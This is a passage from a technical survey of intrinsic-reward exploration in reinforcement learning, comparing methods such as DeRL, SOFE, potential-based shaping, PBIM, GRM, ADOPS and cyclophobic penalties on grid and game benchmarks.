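| 1 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 100 (fastest decay) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| No bonus | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

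A2C solved DeepSea without an intrinsic bonus, but a bonus that decayed too slowly almost completely prevented it from learning. PPO needed a bonus on DeepSea, and when the bonus decayed fastest, PPO did no better than with no bonus. On Hallway, PPO failed at every decay speed tested.

For bonuses based on prediction error, Schäfer and colleagues varied the predictor's learning rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. With A2C and ICM, agents learned neither DeepSea nor Hallway at rates of 10⁻⁷ or below, where the predictor hardly improves and the bonus hardly fades. On DeepSea, every rate from 10⁻⁵ up gave an average of at least 0.90. On Hallway, the average fell from 0.84 at 10⁻⁴ to 0.34 at 10⁻³, so faster decay was not always better.

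The size of the bonus mattered in a similar way. With A2C and a count bonus, the average return on DeepSea was at least 0.93 for every bonus weight β from 0.01 to 2, but it fell to 0.47 at β = 10 and 0.17 at β = 100. On Hallway, only weights between 0.25 and 2 gave a return of about 0.85.

Schäfer and colleagues present non-stationary rewards as one reason bonuses are hard to use, but these tests don't isolate that problem. A bonus that fades slowly is closer to a fixed reward than one that fades quickly, yet slow decay hurt performance most on DeepSea. Changing the amount added to N also changes the size of the bonus. After many visits, adding 0.01 instead of 1 makes it ten times as large. The low scores may therefore come mainly from large bonuses that lasted too long.

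### One policy to explore and one for the task

Schäfer and colleagues propose Decoupled RL (DeRL), which trains two policies. The exploration policy collects all the experience and trains on the total reward as usual. The exploitation policy, which the researchers evaluate, learns from the same experience but uses only the task reward. Its reward never changes, and no old bonuses can distort its learning. In the six-state chain, it could learn to walk to S6 even if the exploration policy usually looped, as long as the exploration policy occasionally reached S6.

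DeRL handled slow decay better than ordinary A2C did. When each visit added only 0.01 to N, the A2C version of DeRL averaged 0.44 on DeepSea and 0.84 on Hallway, while ordinary A2C scored close to zero on both. But when each visit added 100, DeRL averaged 0.17 on Hallway, compared with 0.67 for ordinary A2C. If the bonus fades before the exploration policy has found the goal, the exploitation policy has no useful data to learn from.

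In some tasks, DeRL reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents. But across five sizes of DeepSea and six Hallways, the best version of DeRL had a higher average return than the best ordinary agent with a bonus in only two of the eleven tasks. On the longest Hallway with empty cells beyond the goal, DeRL averaged 0.97 and the best ordinary agent 0.64. Without those cells, DeRL averaged 0.55 and the best ordinary agent 1.16. The comparison slightly favours ordinary agents, because the study tested ten combinations of algorithm and bonus for them and six for DeRL.

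A version of DeRL whose exploitation policy uses deep Q-learning (DQN) did well on DeepSea but averaged no more than 0.02 on any Hallway in this comparison. In tests with other bonus sizes and decay speeds, its highest average on Hallway was 0.34. The A2C version found the best behaviour on most Hallways, but only in some runs.

Schäfer and colleagues attribute much of this inconsistency to the exploitation policy learning from another policy's actions. The A2C and PPO versions correct for the difference by multiplying each update by

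probability of the action under the exploitation policy / probability under the exploration policy

If the exploitation policy would take an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 1% of the time, the factor is 90. A single rare step can therefore change the policy drastically. Some sudden drops in performance coincided with unstable factors, and limiting the factors gave similar results.

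They also tried a penalty that keeps the two policies similar, which made returns less variable in a test with three runs per setting. They say it can also make agents less sensitive to the size and decay of the bonus, but their detailed results hardly support this. The penalty lowered the average return from 0.55 to 0.15 on DeepSea with the slowest decay, and from 0.17 to zero on Hallway with the fastest.

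*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a similar method, developed independently. According to Schäfer and colleagues, it trains the exploration policy on the bonus alone and uses both the exploration and exploitation policies to choose actions. When they tried training on the bonus alone, the two policies differed even more. On DeepSea, the exploitation policy still solved the task, although the exploration policy never achieved a high task return.

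### Training the second policy at the end

Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, tested the idea on harder tasks with simulated robots. Their agents explored with an RND bonus, and they then trained a new policy from scratch on all the collected experience, using only the task reward. In the two tasks where they tracked the bonus, it did not fade to zero during training, and in one, a maze, it grew. An agent trained on the total reward would therefore still have been rewarded for exploring at the end of training.

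On six tasks with a robot hand or a simulated kitchen, one learning algorithm scored an average of 66.7 without a bonus and 84.3 with the extra training, while another rose from 65.6 to 75. On two running tasks with sparse rewards, agents trained with the bonus reached the goal 27.5% of the time, and the new policies reached it 73% of the time. Some new policies reached the goal even in runs where the exploration policy had not.

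A new policy might do better only because it starts without habits learned from early experience. To check this, Mark and colleagues also trained new policies on the same experience with the bonus still included. These did much worse, so removing the bonus accounts for much of the improvement.

Mark and colleagues train the new policy with cautious algorithms, which avoid giving a high value to an action unless the experience supports it. When they used a standard algorithm instead, as Schäfer and colleagues had done, it failed on both tasks they tried because its value estimates grew out of control. A policy that learns only from saved experience can't correct an overestimate by trying the action, as an agent that acts for itself soon would. The method also takes more computation, and the results can depend on the settings for the final training.

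Berseth, an AI researcher, found other evidence that agents with a bonus make poor use of what they discover. In his tests, adding an RND bonus widened the gap between the best experience an agent had collected and the performance of its learned policy.

Later methods take the separation further. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) uses several exploration policies, each with its own bonus, to improve one policy for the task. In *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), teams of agents use exploration policies only during training, so these policies can rely on information the agents will not have later. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training a policy to maximise a bonus may be fundamentally inefficient on hard tasks, and explores by tree search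 instead.

### Giving the agent the counts

Even with a separate policy for the task, the exploration policy's reward keeps changing. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, address this with a method called SOFE, which adds the visit counts to the agent's input. The bonus for entering S3 is then a fixed function of what the agent observes, so the agent can learn a different value for each count.

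They explain the idea with a task whose rewards differ between odd and even steps. Suppose one action earns 1 on odd steps, another earns 1 on even steps, and both otherwise earn nothing. An agent that cannot tell odd from even steps earns 0.5 per step on average, whatever it does. If its input includes whether the step is odd or even, the rewards no longer seem to change, and it can earn 1 on every step. Adding the remaining time to the input, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks with a time limit, works the same way.

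SOFE can also be used with other bonuses, as long as the program can update the extra input from the latest step alone. For E3B, the extra input is the matrix C that records which states the agent has covered in the episode.

In three mazes without a goal, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that agents that saw their counts generally explored more of the maze than agents that earned the same bonuses without seeing them. The researchers also gave trained agents false counts that marked every square except one as visited. The agents headed for that square, which showed that they were using the counts to decide where to go.

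In a maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated actions, agents without a bonus never earned any task reward. A2C, PPO and PPO with memory came close to the best possible return only when they received a count bonus and also had the counts as input, even though PPO with memory could in principle have learned to keep count by itself.

E3B solved a six-room MiniHack task without SOFE. But it needed SOFE to reach the goal consistently in randomly generated mazes from the Procgen benchmark, which also change in appearance every episode.

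The table compares SOFE with DeRL on DeepSea and adds the results that Schäfer and colleagues reported for ordinary agents with a count bonus:

| Method | Size 10 | Size 14 | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C with counts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| PPO with counts | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| DeRL, A2C | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeRL, PPO | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
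| DeRL, DQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| SOFE, A2C | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| SOFE, PPO | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SOFE, DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that SOFE does better than DeRL on the harder grids, but only its DQN version does. The PPO version did worse on every grid than ordinary PPO with a count bonus, and the A2C version did worse than ordinary A2C on four of the five. The two studies used different software and settings, so these differences may have little to do with SOFE. The comparison also lacks a DQN agent with a count bonus but without the extra input, so it is unclear how much of the DQN version's success comes from SOFE.

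### The cost of a larger state space

With SOFE, the agent has to learn about combinations of its position and its counts. This is easy for a first-visit bonus in the six-state chain. The agent only needs to know which states it has visited in the episode, and since it always starts in S1, there are just 16 possible combinations of position and visited states. The 32 × 32 mazes have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of visited squares, although the agent could never produce most of them.

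With lifetime counts, the agent never sees the same input twice, because every step raises one of the counts. A table of Q values would be useless, since each entry would be used only once. SOFE therefore depends on a neural network producing similar outputs for similar counts. Creus Castanyer and colleagues assume that networks are better at this than at following a reward that changes, and their maze results support that assumption.

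The extra input can also be large. For E3B, the matrix C has 512 × 512 entries, and the agent needs another network to process it. In a three-dimensional world of 120 × 120 units, Creus Castanyer and colleagues grouped positions into 5 × 5 squares, which reduced the counts to a 24 × 24 grid. Agents given these counts explored more of the map, but a designer has to know which features of the environment to count.

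Even an agent with access to its visit counts may have to learn from experience that an unvisited state gives a bonus. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds the bonus directly to the estimated value of an action, which encourages the agent to try the action before receiving any reward for it. On DeepSea without a task reward, agents using this method visited every reachable state at every grid size tested, while agents using RND did not.

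SOFE helps an agent maximise its bonus, which is useful only if the bonus encourages the right behaviour. In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, a better learner would just skip the inspection more reliably. SOFE also cannot help in the six-state chain with its original fixed bonuses, because the reward there is already stationary.

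## Intrinsic rewards designed so that loops earn nothing

A designer can change the form of a bonus, rather than shrink it, so that the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. The best-known way is potential-based shaping, in which the agent loses what it earned when it retraces its steps. A simpler design penalises the agent for repeating itself.

### Charging the agent for going back

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it an extra reward for moving closer. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned the reward for heading towards the goal and lost nothing for heading away. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar case in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. According to *A Unified Framework for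 Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the bicycle agent's failure motivated the theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999.

The theorem applies to rewards built from a potential, a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to every state s. A move from s to s′ earns an added reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a reward, and moving back costs about as much. Over a longer path, nearly everything cancels. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the Φ(s₁) term. After T steps, the total is

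γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policies stay the same. Malomgré and Simoens wrongly attribute this property to any bonus that depends only on the state.

In tasks that end, the designer also has to set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, which the agent can then increase by choosing where to finish.

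### The six-state chain with a potential

Suppose we replace the original bonuses with shaping rewards based on a potential of 1 in S1, S2 and S3 and 0 in the other states. Moving between two of those three states earns γ − 1, or −0.01 at γ = 0.99. Stepping from S3 into S4 earns −1, stepping back earns 0.99, and the last two moves to S6 earn no shaping reward.

Going from S2 to S3 and back therefore earns

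−(1 − γ) − γ(1 − γ) = −(1 − γ²) = −0.02

With the original bonuses, the same round earned 1.99. The totals from S1 are:

| Policy | Extrinsic value | Shaping reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to S6 | 9.61 | −1 | 8.61 |
| Looping forever | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Walking to S6 is better by 9.61 with or without the shaping reward. The two policies receive the same total shaping reward at every discount factor, so raising γ no longer makes the loop more attractive.

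Bahrpeyma points out that a loop can still earn some shaping reward. If the potential is minus the number of steps to S6, it is −3 in S3 and −4 in S2, and going from S3 to S2 and back earns about 0.06. But looping from S3 forever earns a total shaping reward of 3, the same as walking to S6, so the agent gains no advantage by looping.

### The goal can still be hard to find

The theorem does not imply that shaping helps the agent find S6, and the first potential above may hinder it, because stepping into the gap brings an immediate penalty of 1. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping affects the behavior of a tabular Q-learning agent in the same way as starting its value estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero, provided the agent chooses actions by a rule such as ε-greedy. In the chain, this means starting with estimates of 1 for S1 to S3 and zero for S4 and S5. Learning would eventually correct these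 estimates, but until then they would favor staying near the start.

A good potential gives the agent better initial estimates of how valuable each state is. Ng and colleagues suggested using each state's value under the best policy, and found that this sped up learning in a grid world. In the chain, this potential rises from 9.61 in S1 to 10 in S5. Every move to the right then has a total reward of 0, and every move back has a total reward of about −0.2, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead would walk to S6. However, a designer would have to solve the task first to know these values.

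Potential-based shaping can work with only partial knowledge of the task. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) used a grid world where agents have to block lasers so that others can pass, but earn a reward only for reaching the exit. Agents learned a good policy much faster when potential-based shaping rewarded each of them the first time it crossed a laser. The longer this reward was delayed, up to four steps, the smaller the benefit. The shaping relied on knowing that agents had to cross the lasers. Molinghen and Lenaerts note that such knowledge is often missing, and novelty bonuses are popular because they do not require it.

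### Converting a novelty bonus

Novelty bonuses don't fit the original theorem, which requires the shaping reward for a move to depend only on the states before and after it. A count bonus also depends on the agent's earlier visits. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time, but an ordinary count bonus still doesn't qualify, because no later penalty cancels it.

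Forbes and colleagues make the agent pay it back at the end of the episode. In their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), the agent earns its usual bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on until the last of T steps, when it receives

−(F₀/γᵀ⁻¹ + F₁/γᵀ⁻² + … + F_(T−2)/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting, so the intrinsic return of every episode is exactly zero. At any point, the bonuses the agent has already collected will be subtracted later, and any it collects from then on will also cancel. Its next action therefore cannot change the intrinsic return.

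The proof requires an episodic task and a bonus that does not depend on the agent's later actions. Count-based bonuses, ICM and RND meet the second condition. Empowerment, which rewards states where the agent's actions strongly influence what happens next, generally does not.

Forbes and colleagues intend the delay to let the agent follow the bonuses early in training and learn only later that they cancel. But the large penalty at the end can also teach it that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, and the goal is often one of them. A normalised version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final correction is close to zero on average.

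In their later 2024 paper, Forbes and colleagues generalise the method to GRM, the correction that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested in MiniGrid. GRM can cancel each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps. With D = 10, an agent looping in the chain earns 1 on each of its first ten steps and then 1 − 1/γ¹⁰, or about −0.11, on every later step. With D = 0 there is no bonus, and with a very long delay GRM becomes PBIM. They also prove that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies.

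### Stalling on the way to the door

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on DoorKey with the episodic bonus β/n, which can make it worthwhile for the agent to stall on the way to the goal. The table shows how many million training steps each method needed and how many steps the agents then took per episode, for a weak bonus (β = 0.005, γ = 0.99) and a strong one (β = 0.025, γ = 0.995):

| Method | Training, weak | Episode, weak | Training, strong | Episode, strong |
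|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| Unconverted bonus | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.39 | 36.2 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 8.71 | 36.9 | 1.67 | 37.5 |

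With the strong bonus, agents trained on the unconverted reward took about 25 more steps than necessary, which is consistent with stalling. GRM with a ten-step delay removed the extra steps and shortened training by about 80%. With the weak bonus, there was little stalling to prevent, and some conversions slowed learning considerably. Each row seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

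The best delay also depends on the task. Forbes and colleagues scaled up an RND bonus that did not help on Cliff Walking, a small grid where the agent must walk along a cliff without falling off. Agents without a bonus found the best route after about 500 episodes, while those with unconverted RND needed about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. Agents with the normalised conversions learned about as quickly as those with no bonus. But in the final test, only agents with no bonus or with D = 1 took the shortest route in all ten runs. The unnormalised version with D = 10, which had done very well on DoorKey, did worst.

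### When the correction is too large

The penalty that cancels earlier bonuses at the end of an episode becomes extreme when episodes are long. For an agent that earns a bonus of 1 per step at γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 170 after 100 steps and about 2.3 million after 1,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that this ruins learning on Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents trained with PBIM and RND never scored a point.

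GRM did best with a delay of one step but still scored significantly lower than plain RND. PIES, which lowers the weight of the bonus to zero, did well at first, but its scores dropped as the weight approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. The game is hard enough that agents apparently needed the bonus even late in training, so the changes that protect the best policy in theory made the learned policy worse.

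Forbes and colleagues propose ADOPS, which corrects a bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are best. It estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. If an action is worse for the task, ADOPS lowers its bonus until the action is also worse overall, and if an action is among the best for the task, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary. With exact values and the chain's original rewards, stepping back from S3 to S2 reduces the extrinsic value by 0.20 but brings more bonuses later. ADOPS would therefore change the bonus of 1 for that step to a penalty of about 0.78, just enough to make leaving better.

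Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS lets the intrinsic return depend on what the agent does. It also works without episodes and never has to remove the bonus altogether. Its guarantee assumes accurate value estimates and an algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Because the estimates are poor early in training, a variant, ADOPES, phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPES did significantly better than plain RND, so a correction does not have to weaken exploration. But the evidence covers only one game and one type of bonus.

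### Shaping based on what the agent knows

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to subtracting the agent's bonuses from its reward at the end of an episode, because what it has learned remains useful in the next one. They describe learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a larger decision problem whose state includes where the agent is now and everything it has observed so far.

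The value of such a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward an ideal learner could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing yet. The value of information is the increase in expected reward due to what it has learned. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the search for the goal, while watching a noisy television has none. Lidayan and colleagues argue that bonuses mislead agents when they measure these two values poorly.

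They define a potential φ over the whole history h instead of the current state:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

If φ never falls and has an upper limit, then for any margin ε, there is a point in training after which the best policy under the shaped reward earns within ε of the best possible task return. This is because φ eventually gets so close to its limit that it can't rise by more than ε. A stronger theorem applies to meta-learning, in which the program learns a learning algorithm for a family of tasks. There, every potential of this kind preserves the best algorithm, and no other form of added reward does so in all cases.

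In the chain, φ could be the number of different states the agent has ever entered. An agent that has entered only S1 to S3 earns −0.03 for another step of looping and 0.96 for entering S4, so the shaping reward leads it across the gap. Once it has entered all six states, every step earns −0.06 wherever it goes, so the shaping reward no longer favours any state.

Lidayan and colleagues tested the same idea with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, so at γ = 0.9 a new lever always earned 0.9 more than a familiar one. Agents tried more levers than they did without shaping and still settled on the right one. Agents given a bonus for varying their recent choices kept switching away from the right lever.

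The meta-learning test used two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, with ten pulls per task. The potential was the number of pulls on the first machine to pay out. With this potential, the program learned a good strategy sooner and still reached the best one. When the same number was used directly as a bonus, the program learned to stay with the first machine to pay out, even when it was the 10% machine.

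The most realistic test was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to climb one slope to build up speed for the other. It loses 1 on every step until it reaches a flag. Lidayan and colleagues compared three rewards based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- A direct bonus for distance took the car further early in training. Later, the agents learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus, which is the same trap as in the chain.
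- Ordinary potential-based shaping preserved the best policy but did not help the agents learn. Lidayan and colleagues suspect that the cause was the penalty each time the car rolled back, which it has to do to build up speed.
- A potential based on the greatest distance so far does not penalise rolling back. With a smoothed version of it, agents learned to reach the flag sooner and did not fall into the trap.

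These results favour rewarding lasting progress rather than the current state, but the designers still had to know that distance from the bottom mattered. Many novelty bonuses also need redesigning, because prediction errors can go down as well as up. For the curiosity bonus ICM, Lidayan and colleagues suggest a potential based on the predictor's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, which an agent cannot keep raising by watching a noisy television.

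### A guarantee about the best policy, not about learning

Bahrpeyma's framework compares all these methods by how the added reward changes, what information changes it and what its designers have proved. The theorems above apply directly only to methods that add to the task reward, not to those that replace it. If the potential follows a schedule, the theorem for changing potentials applies once the state includes the time. If the potential depends on the agent's own network, a proof may hold only for a much larger problem that includes the network, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

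Replay buffers create another difficulty when the potential changes after a move is stored. Suppose the potential was 1 in both S2 and S3 when the agent moved between them, and has since risen to 1.1 in both. Recomputing both terms gives −0.011 for the move. Updating only the term for the state the agent entered gives 0.089, so the agent would learn that looping earns reward. Bahrpeyma notes that updating both terms avoids this error, but that the reward still changes during training.

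Even a correctly computed potential does not guarantee what an agent will learn in limited time. In theory, adding a constant to every potential should make no difference, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which it measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus eventually becomes nearly harmless, but not that this happens before training ends.

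Forbes and colleagues reply that agents will eventually unlearn any misleading associations, but this is true only if the agents keep exploring and learning. The guarantee is still useful because, if an agent with a correctly shaped reward keeps looping, the designer knows that looping is not its best policy and can look for the cause in exploration or training rather than in the reward. EIPO also tries to protect the task reward, but by adjusting the weight of the bonus during training.

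### Penalising repetition

*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (Wagner, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty instead of a bonus. If the agent repeats an action in a state where it has already taken that action during the episode, the step just before the repetition receives a reward of −1. Each further repetition subtracts another 1.

Adding this penalty to the original bonuses in the chain would cancel the bonus of 1 on nearly every step of the loop. The agent might still make one short detour before leaving S3, but it could not gain by looping. With half the penalty, each step would still earn 0.5, and the trap would remain.

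Used on its own, the penalty also helps the agent explore. Wagner and colleagues point out that a count bonus at first makes an action the agent has just tried look better than an untried one, because it has already earned a reward. With the penalty, actions that lead in circles get a negative value while untried ones stay at zero, so the agent tries something new. In the chain, this would push the agent into the gap even if it had never entered S6.

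In a large DoorKey maze, agents with the penalty found the goal within 10,000 steps, while agents with a count bonus did not. The method learned faster than its competitors on three of six MiniGrid tasks, with three runs per setting. It also solved a MiniHack river task that RIDE and RND could not solve.

Some of this success comes from another part of the method. The agent learns separate values for several cropped views of its surroundings, so a useless action in one place, such as walking into a wall, also looks useless elsewhere. These views also improved a method that lacked the penalty. The agent stores its values in a table, and it struggled on tasks with many differently coloured objects. When Wagner and colleagues gave all objects the same colour, it learned two of the larger key corridors with less experience than NovelD.

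Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty comes with no proof that the best policy stays the same, and it could change in tasks that require repetition. For example, if a door opened only after 20 presses of the same button, with no visible change in between, the penalties could add up to more than a reward of 10 behind the door, and the agent would be better off leaving it closed.
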